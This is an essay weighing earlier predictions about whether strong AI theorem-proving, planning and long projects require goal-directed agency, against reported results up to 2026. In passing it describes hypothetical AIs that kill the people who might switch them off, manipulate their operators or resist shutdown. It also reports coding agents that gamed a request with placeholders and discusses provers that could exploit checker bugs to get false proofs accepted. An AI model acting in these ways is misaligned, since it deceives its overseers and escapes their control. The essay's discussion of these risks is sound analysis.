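Yudkowsky believed that whoever first built a dangerously powerful AI would have to use it for some drastic act that stopped everyone else from building one. He wanted the act to require as little dangerous thinking from the AI as possible, so he and Ngo discussed whether proving theorems might be safer than other work. Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems that another program set. His intuition was that it could become far better than humans at proofs "without having goals about real-world outcomes".

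Yudkowsky answered, as he did with red and blue cars, that the abilities overlap more than Ngo supposed, so skill at proofs could well carry over to manipulating people, though he didn't say it must. He said that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would immediately make that his main line of research.

He then imagined aliens who offer humanity a safe superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers that satisfy a + b = c. He saw "a plausible though not certain road" to success. People could try to build a shallow mind that learns a huge number of proof patterns by playing against itself and searches very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as humans do. His model of intelligence did not rule this out.

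Ngo suggested that mathematics is much more about pattern recognition than running a company is, while a chief executive needs coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor their own thinking. Yudkowsky replied with his remark about goals, by which he meant that people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said a machine might work more like GPT-3 inside but would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" to direct the search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a network that suggests promising moves and a separate search that compares where they lead. Yudkowsky thought such a framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. A non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems would therefore plausibly be much easier to build, though he acknowledged that this might turn out to be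 wrong.

He considered science more dangerous than mathematics, partly because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world and often have to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. He was unsure of this contrast, because human mathematicians also infer hidden causes from what they observe, and that habit may be inseparable from mathematics.

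Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a machine could prove hard theorems without goals of its own, and he never claimed otherwise. His claim was narrower and mostly concerned the search around the network.

### Odds on a gold medal

Two months later Yudkowsky discussed a more concrete test with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. The test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records both men's odds that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4%, but said he would not be surprised by a silver or bronze.

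Christiano treated the figures as exactly 8% and 16% and worked out how much credit each forecaster should get:

if an AI wins gold: log₂(16 / 8) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

if none does: log₂(92 / 84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

One bit is a likelihood ratio of two, so in principle someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Christiano agreed that real observers should update less, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

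Others doubted that a medal would show much. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, pointed out that programs for solving systems of equations could already handle most Olympiad geometry once somebody translated the problem into algebra. In 2015 a collection of such special methods might have earned 35 of the 42 points without being able to attempt the last problem. Christiano had raised his odds because a lucky set of problems could give a machine a gold.

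Neither forecast mentioned agency, but Yudkowsky, who is remembered for linking hard thinking to goals, expected machine mathematics sooner than Christiano did.

### From school problems to gold medals

Of the systems discussed here, Google's Minerva, released in June 2022, is the closest to a base model. Google further trained a large language model on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, still only to predict the next piece of text. On MATH, a collection of problems from American school competitions, Minerva got 33.6% right with one attempt per problem. When it made many attempts and submitted the most common answer, it got 50.3%. This kind of voting doesn't require judging which attempts are promising, so it does not direct a search as AlphaZero's framework does.

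Minerva showed that a model can solve competition mathematics at this level without training on outcomes or persistent pursuit of a goal. It was not a theorem prover, though. MATH problems require a final answer rather than a proof, and Minerva sometimes reached the right answer through faulty steps.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, worked in Lean, a programming language in which people can write proofs for a computer to check. Take the formula for the sum of the first *n* numbers:

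1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

A prover may decide to use induction, and Lean then replaces the original goal with two smaller ones. The formula has to hold for n = 1, which is obvious, and if it holds for some *n* it has to hold for the next number as well:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

AlphaProof's network generated steps such as "use induction" and estimated how promising the resulting proof goals were. A tree search in the style of AlphaZero explored these steps, and Lean rejected invalid ones. During training, successful proofs strengthened the network, so AlphaProof was trained on outcomes in the full sense. For the hardest problems, it also generated variations of the problem and trained on those before trying the original again, which comes close to the training Ngo had imagined.

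AlphaProof solved three problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and a companion program solved a geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, so AlphaProof did not meet the conditions of Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem. AlphaProof is the nearest match to Yudkowsky's sketch of a prover that combines learned patterns with an outer search. Its only possible actions were steps in a proof, so it could not pursue a goal outside mathematics.

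A year later, general language models overtook this approach. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, an experimental reasoning model took the 2025 problems in two sessions, as the pupils did. It read the official wording, used no tools or internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei stressed that the method was not specific to the task. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points and reaching gold-medal level. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini, trained by reinforcement learning on problems that included proofs, also worked in ordinary language and got the same score. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest.

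A commenter on the forecasting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had proposed settling the matter by whether an AI built before 15 July 2025 would fully solve enough of that year's problems. Under this rule, Yudkowsky won his bit.

The models reached gold without Lean, and they didn't need an outer search like AlphaProof's, in which a program scores positions in a tree of proof steps. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught them to guide some of the search themselves, by trying an approach in writing, judging it and changing course. The result is not entirely clear-cut, because Google's system also explored several lines of reasoning at once and then combined them.

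### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid cannot do this, so if the equations allow it, they stop describing the fluid correctly at that point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations do allow it when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

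OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company ran the effort. The model had been in training for only a few days and was already much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time. It worked as many agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message other agents in their group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

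The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Across 10,000 agents, that averages about 270 messages each, or three an hour, and 13 million tokens each, as much text as a hundred novels. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at millions of dollars.

Quanta Magazine calls the agents autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both parts of that description matter. The staff did not supply the argument. They did make most of the decisions about where to look:

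- They chose the problems and gave different groups different versions of each, including some easier problems.
- About 100 agents solved one of these in roughly 50 hours, proving that a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from every group, and put these into new prompts.
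- They replaced the model with a further trained version while the work was under way.

This arrangement is a kind of outer framework, since it directed the search. People and language models ran it and made decisions by reading intermediate results, whereas AlphaZero calculates a score for every position. The arrangement also complicates Ngo's comparison with running a company. The project needed coherence over several days, a memory of earlier results and decisions about which work to abandon. Much of this came from the staff and the exchange of messages, so the success does not show that a single agent had these abilities.

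There was also a good deal of human mathematics to build on. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a promising way to make the equations break down, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took it up about a year before OpenAI's announcement. In August 2026, with the help of Anthropic's models, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a related breakdown for fluids without viscosity. Credit for OpenAI's later result is in dispute because OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of the pair's work. OpenAI denies having seen that work before the pair released it.

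In November the pair extended the Navier–Stokes result to the case with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that they used AI heavily.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that starts from a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

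In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but while trying it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have the real part Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. The employee had set the goal but had not suggested the approach that led to this result.

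Alpöge released a full proof on 20 November, and the human contribution was much larger than in most recent AI results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. For a sum over the primes up to some size X, Claude suggested chaining together about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, a number that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to one of the ideas, to 16 November.

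Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis seems to have required the expertise of the human who guided Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the magazine contrasted the proof with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof shows only that Claude could succeed when working with an expert, but the OpenAI results show that a model often needs no expert to direct it.

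The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent programs confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted every step.

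The proof surprised most forecasters. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that a group of expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. These forecasts were about difficulty and timing, not agency. Yudkowsky reacted by saying that people had named the hypothesis in advance more often than any other result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The best-known example is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI given the task of proving it turns the solar system into computing hardware to help. The example illustrates what a superintelligent agent might do with such a goal, but it does not imply that only such an agent could find the proof, so here too the prediction that the feat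 would need goal-directed agency was never actually made.

### Whether a subgoal is a goal

All these provers set subgoals, as Yudkowsky said human mathematicians do. Whether that makes them agents depends on what "agent" means, as the proof by induction illustrates.

A prover that writes "it is enough to show that the formula passes from *n* to the next number" gives no evidence that it was trained on outcomes, because textbooks are full of such sentences and Minerva learned to write them by imitation. The prover is doing internal search if it chooses induction because it predicts that the two remaining problems will be easier than the original, but not if it writes the sentence only because problems of this shape usually continue that way. Returning to the step after the algebra goes wrong is persistent pursuit, even if it lasts only a few minutes. A subgoal is rarely the prover's own goal,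 since a prover that finds a shorter proof has no reason to finish the longer one.

*A case for AI alignment being difficult* makes a related distinction between checking a proof and searching for one. The rules of a formal system determine whether a proof of Fermat's last theorem is correct, regardless of its effects on the world. But people searching for the proof do think about consequences, including those of spending their time on one thought rather than another. A prover can mostly ignore this on a school problem. With thousands of possible approaches and 88 hours of work, choosing what to think about becomes a large part of the task.

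| System | Trained on outcomes | Internal search | Persistent pursuit | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | No | Unknown | No | No sign |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, in an explicit tree | Within one problem | No |
| Olympiad models of 2025 | Yes | Probably, in their written reasoning | Within one session | No sign |
| Navier–Stokes agents | Almost certainly | Yes | For days, with staff redirecting them | No sign |
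| Claude on the Riemann hypothesis | Almost certainly | Yes | For weeks, with Alpöge guiding it | No sign |

OpenAI's effort accidentally tested the last column. The staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Agents running on the same model worked towards whichever conclusion they were assigned, and later dropped other Millennium problems when the staff reassigned them, so their mathematical targets evidently came from the instructions. A model with hidden aims might also follow such instructions, so the episode doesn't rule out other kinds of goals.

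A prover that aimed to pass the check by any means could exploit a bug in Lean to get a false proof accepted. Breitner, a Lean developer who wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, discusses this risk in *Riemann con leche* (2026). AI models became very good at finding bugs in such checkers during 2026, but Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one unless explicitly asked to. This is mildly reassuring, particularly after the coding agents that filled Bun with placeholders to satisfy the literal wording of a request. However, it concerns only cheating within mathematics, and an agent that spends four days on fluid equations in an isolated system has few opportunities to reveal any other goals.

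### How the claims of 2021 fared

- **A prover can far surpass humans without goals about the world (Ngo): cannot be scored.** The systems of 2026 prove theorems that had defeated people for generations, and nothing in the accounts of their work suggests such goals. Nobody has established that they lack them, though. They are also general models, whereas Ngo had in mind an AI trained on theorems.
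- **A GPT-like prover needs an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search (Yudkowsky): partly refuted.** Language models won Olympiad gold without one. He was speaking of superhuman provers, and at that level people and groups of agents still did much of the directing in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann projects. Neither account describes a search like AlphaZero's.
- **A superhuman formal prover that is not agentic is plausible, and easier to build (Yudkowsky): cannot be scored.** No system of this kind has solved a Millennium problem. General models working as agents got there first, which counts a little against "easier". It may only mean that developers put their money into systems they could also sell for other work.
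- **A shallow mind with a deep search might prove the ABC conjecture (Yudkowsky): cannot be scored.** He said only that he could not rule it out. AlphaProof resembles his sketch and came within a point of Olympiad gold with its companion, which is far below research of that difficulty.
- **Skill at proofs is likely to carry over to influencing the world (Yudkowsky): cannot be scored.** The models behind the 2026 proofs learned from text about everything, and developers also train such models to program and use tools. A fair test would need a prover of the same strength that had learned nothing but mathematics, which somebody could then set to work on an ordinary errand.

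## Making plans

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Planning is so close to the definition of goal-directed agency that one might expect every good planner to be an agent. Yudkowsky seemed to argue this in 2021, when he told Ngo that a planning system that isn't consequentialist would be "nonwet water". Several critics of language models made a different, testable claim. They said that a system trained to predict text cannot plan at all unless engineers add a separate part that searches through possible actions or checks the result.

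### A planner that only writes plans down

Ngo had asked about a system that plans much better than any human but only writes its plans down for people to read. He wondered why it could not be as free of goals when it makes plans as the visual cortex is when it recognizes objects. Yudkowsky replied that the goal is in the plan itself, because a good plan for building a molecular machine is a path through time that ends with the machine, whatever produced the plan. He also saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person read a DNA sequence and retype it into an email, instead of having the computer send it straight to a laboratory.

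Yudkowsky made this point without assuming a mind by imagining a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. The device has no thoughts or wishes, but it would still be deadly, because killing the people who might switch it off would lead to more paperclips.

Ngo then described a more modest planner. Given a hypothetical situation and a goal, it writes a plan to get from one to the other. For instance, it might plan the evacuation of a city that doesn't exist. The plan would work if the city were real, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the world where it runs. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system makes sense and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But if someone gives it the actual world as its hypothetical, it becomes the dangerous planner he had in mind, even though nothing inside it has changed and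 it still doesn't care about anything.

He also worried that ordinary training might not produce this planner, just as natural selection rewarded reproduction without producing animals that explicitly aim to reproduce. Another worry was that a plan that would manipulate or kill its readers in an imaginary situation might do the same to its actual readers. Ngo hoped that training could at least tilt a planner towards spending 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

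Soares expected readers to object that writing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous version, stressing that anybody can add a single instruction to carry out whatever the planner writes. Karnofsky had stressed in 2012 that programmers can leave this instruction out.

Yudkowsky's claim about nonwet water cannot be scored as a prediction, because it follows from what a good plan is and no experiment could refute it. If a laboratory built a superb planner and somehow proved that it had no goals of its own, Yudkowsky could accept the proof and point out that its plans still lead to chosen results. The only exception would be a plan that leads to no particular result, and nobody would call that a good plan.

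Yudkowsky's view also leaves open whether a planner wants anything. He warned Ngo against imagining a deep difference in "agentiness" between the two planners, as if only one had goals and drives. His warning is a reason to fear planners without motives, but it does not imply that planning requires motives, so a language model that plans well and wants nothing would fit his view.

How dangerous a plan is depends on the problem. Yudkowsky noted that a one-line program can safely print an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. He thought the danger came from how hard the system has to work to find a plan that succeeds. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, extends this idea by imagining a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work.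 Most plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. A system that only lists plans therefore has the same difficulty as one that acts in finding a plan that is both effective and harmless.

Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument could be made about winning a chess game against a grandmaster, where it clearly fails. He guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He granted that it might succeed for taking over the galaxy, but then someone has to explain why it would also succeed for curing cancer. Chess and pure mathematics are isolated from the rest of the world, though, so neither shows where the argument starts to succeed among tasks that depend on people and physical things.

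### Why text predictors were supposed to fail

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard in March of that year, put the architectural claim bluntly. One slide has the title "Limitations of LLMs: no planning!" LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Meta, gave an argument about errors. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

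P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

LeCun's proposed redesign has a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from an imagined series of actions. An objective measures how far that state is from the goal, and the system searches for the actions that make this distance smallest. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The system first plans broad steps, such as getting to the airport and taking a flight, then breaks them into smaller ones, such as going down to the street and finding a taxi. At a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said that people can reason and plan because they can foresee the results of their actions.

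LeCun's slides also object that a language model does a fixed amount of computing for each token. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) had made the same objection a month earlier. Its example is a yes-or-no question about whether a statement follows from a set of facts. Some such questions take an enormous amount of computing, but a model answers all of them equally fast. The paper concludes that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification" and mostly retrieve something similar from memory.

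As a remedy, the group proposed having the model suggest plans and a separate program check them, returning any errors to the model until a plan passes. They doubted that a model could check plans itself. When GPT-4 tried to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, criticizing its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

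The writer Cal Newport made the firmest version of the claim in March 2024, when he wrote that language models cannot perform true planning, however large they are or intensely they are trained, because they cannot simulate the future. In one of his examples, GPT-4 was asked for a sensible poem whose last line reverses the first. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to finish with "Crowd the across voice his heard I." A human poet would have looked for a first line that also works backwards.

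A reader of Newport's post answered the argument about fixed computing by pointing out that every token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so a model that writes out intermediate steps does more computing before it answers. LeCun's formula treats every error as final, but a model can recover from one by writing "that move isn't allowed" and trying another. In 2024 these were only possibilities, and Kambhampati and colleagues had found that asking models to reason step by step helped little with planning. Yudkowsky had noticed in 2021 that people could run MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, at a greater search depth but couldn't do the same with GPT-3. This was partly why he didn't expect general AI to look like GPT-3.

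These critics were all talking about internal search. They did not say that a planner needs goals of its own, though LeCun's design would give the planner a built-in objective and make it more agent-like than a chatbot.

### Stacking blocks

Kambhampati's group had been measuring the problem since 2022 with a test called *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). In its most cited part, a model has to rearrange a few coloured blocks with one hand, which holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. In one small problem, the blue block stands on the orange block, and the red and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one. The model has to lift the blue block and put it down before it can pick up the orange one.

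To find out whether models use the rules or their memories of similar texts, the group also wrote a "mystery" version with misleading words. "Object b craves object c" means that b stands on c, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The same four steps solve both versions, with the blue block as object b and the orange block as object c:

| Plain version | Mystery version |
|---|---|
| Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
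| Put down the blue block | Succumb object b |
| Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

The prompt gives every rule in the new words, so a patient person could solve the mystery version without guessing that it is about blocks. For a classical planner, a program that searches through sequences of actions, the two versions are identical. A checking program accepts any plan that works, so GPT-4 got credit for a six-step answer to a problem that takes four.

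The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which need between 2 and 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared many models on it a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model:

| System | Plain | Mystery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one solved example | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with no example | 62.6% | 0.8% |
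| o1-preview, with no example | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 scored far lower on the mystery version, which is good evidence that it relied on familiar words. The researchers then told it exactly how to translate the mystery terms back into blocks, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. A system that could both translate and plan would have scored nearly as well as it did on the plain version.

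The results for o1-preview were much better but uneven. It solved 37.3% of problems when random strings of letters and digits replaced the misleading words, and 23.6% of 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible. The model recognized only 27 of these as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54 others. It once defended a wrong answer by arguing that block *a* was on block *c* because *a* was somewhere above *c* in the tower. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

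Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a new kind of system, an approximate reasoner rather than an approximate retriever like earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up on o1, still recommends pairing such models with a program that checks their output. The group's February 2024 paper had already excluded step-by-step training from its claim in a footnote, as a change in the nature of the training. It is therefore fairer to criticize that paper's title, which said flatly that language models can't plan and is probably what most readers remembered, than to accuse the group of moving the goalposts.

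### Competing with specialized planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including deliveries by truck and puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, so they had no way to write a search program and run it. The classical planners got half an hour per task on one processor core. A later version of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. The table gives the number of tasks each system solved:

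| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

The largest gap is between GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning, and the three reasoning models. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement to its training for problems that require reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case for the architectural claim, because DeepSeek published its method. The finished model writes a single stream of text, one token at a time, with no search program attached. It solved fewer tasks than the planners, but far more than a system that cannot plan would.

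The long plans also count against LeCun's argument about errors. GPT-5 found a working plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts. A system that makes no corrections needs an error rate below about one in 2,500 steps to have an even chance of getting that many steps right. Either GPT-5's error rate was already that low, or it caught its mistakes while reasoning. The arithmetic in the formula is correct, but it gives no reason to expect the error rate, *e*, to stay high.

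A model can write a long plan without looking far ahead. In the block puzzles, Gemini often took every tower apart, put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, and it requires keeping careful track of the blocks but hardly any comparing of alternatives. The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. Looking ahead matters more in Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a maze and can get one stuck in a corner for good. Gemini solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Classical planners also still have a decisive advantage when a task demands the shortest possible plan.

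Memory may explain some of the success with random names. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone, as when it identified a puzzle about pushing things on a grid as Sokoban. But it never recognized the other four, and random names only reduced the number of tasks it solved there from 141 to 134. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes up to the limit of 65,536 tokens. Reasoning models thus have something like the adjustable depth that Yudkowsky found lacking in GPT-3, but they use vastly more energy than a classical planner, which can solve some of the tasks in seconds.

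LeCun has not changed his mind. In Gamble's interview with him, *AI for the Real World*, he calls written reasoning "a very, very inefficient way" of making a text predictor approach real reasoning, which he regards as a kind of search. The cost figures support him on the inefficiency. Brown University (2026) reports that in April he described language models as essentially a dead end. By then his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to pursue world models.

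### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2021, Ngo raised a question that bears on all these results. He asked whether writing a poem line by line, thinking only a few words ahead, was a central example of planning, given that the whole poem might still end up highly polished. To him, search meant considering many possibilities, and the poet might have considered only a couple. Yudkowsky answered that planning is one way to succeed at search and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever the details, which left open whether the poet was planning.

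In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word, without much forethought. This model does not write out any reasoning before it answers, so any planning had to happen within its layers.

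The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to a recognizable idea. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature to test whether it mattered, Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The earlier words of the line usually changed to suit the new ending. For example, after a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced a line about a meadow. The same intervention elsewhere in the text had no effect.

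This is planning in a modest sense, because Claude represents a word it has not yet reached, and that word influences the words leading up to it. But Claude plans only one line ahead, and the experiment does not show that it compares the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" would lead to. As with look-ahead in chess networks, there is much stronger evidence that the model represents a target than that it searches among possible targets.

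Other researchers have found that the ability varies between models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as a plan only if the model's representation of a later word helps cause both that word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" will follow. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from three families of models at the end of the first line, but of the models they tested, only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 relied on it.

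*What's the plan?* seems more encouraging, because its method of steering a model's internal activity could change the upcoming rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. But steering may add a signal that wasn't there. It shows that a model can write towards a target once it has one, but not that it can choose the target unaided.

There is also some evidence that a language model can form a world model, which LeCun considers essential. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies a language model that moves through a small grid towards a goal. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could recover a rough map of where it and the goal were, and several of its upcoming moves. Many moves that looked foolish made sense given the errors in that map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information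 about the layout and more about the next move. So a text predictor can hold a crude model of a world, at least when that world is as simple as a small grid.

The claim that text predictors cannot plan without an added search module is **partly refuted**. Reasoning models rival specialized planners on puzzles with complete rules, and at least one does well without such a module. But these models were also trained on outcomes, and their long written reasoning lets them try and reject steps much as a search program does. The critics were nearly right about models that answer at once. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 harder tasks, and researchers have so far found only short look-ahead in such models' internal computation. These puzzles don't test LeCun's wider claim that planning in the physical world requires a model learned from video and other sensory data. The prompts list every possible action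 and its effects, which nobody can do for a trip to Paris, and the models only had to write the plans, not carry them out over several days.

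## Completing long projects without supervision

The planning tests ended once a model wrote out its plan. Anyone carrying out a plan over several weeks will find that a supplier has closed or an experiment has failed, and must look for another way to get the same result. In November 2023 Soares argued that the ability to do this is nearly the same thing as wanting. Unlike most of the older claims about agency, at least part of his has held up well.

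### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when writers who had expected agents would change their minds. He replied that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as original large-scale engineering or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". He thought an AI that succeeded at such tasks without starting to want more things would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

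He used "want" in a behaviourist sense, which implies nothing about feelings or the machine's inner workings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, which is the same as persistent pursuit. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

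Soares's argument starts from the size and disorder of the world. A biologist can't write down a full year of experiments in advance, because every result changes what to try next. If each experiment can turn out in three ways, a complete plan for ten experiments has to cover 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. It is far easier for someone to look at each result, work out what it means and return to the original question. A researcher who took up a new question after every setback would rarely answer any of them. Soares thought this habit of returning to the original question looks like wanting to an outside observer.

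Soares added a second claim and admitted that he was giving even less argument for it. A system has to pursue some target to do well at long tasks, but the target need not be the one its developers trained it for or the one its user asked for. Early humans wanted good meals and admiring friends, and those desires led to many descendants until people invented contraception. Soares expected an AI to end up with a similar mix of goals that had merely accompanied success in training, and then to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. His first claim, that long tasks require persistent pursuit, could be true even if AIs don't develop goals of their own.

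### The model and the loop

Christiano objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X, since it could answer the same question about Y. If wanting X only means that a system asked for X proposes good strategies and adapts them to obstacles, its user can change what it wants by typing a different prompt. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to choose or test what the AI wants. Christiano therefore thought that Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between two meanings of "want". He expected AI systems to end up wanting reward, but he denied that this followed from success at long tasks.

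Surprises don't obviously change this, because someone can ask the model again after each one. In the biologist's laboratory, an assistant could type in the day's results every evening and ask what to do tomorrow to answer the original question. The model would need no lasting aim, because each evening's question would state the aim, and a simple program could do the assistant's job. One commenter compared this to a corporation, which can achieve a long-term goal that the parts doing the work don't have.

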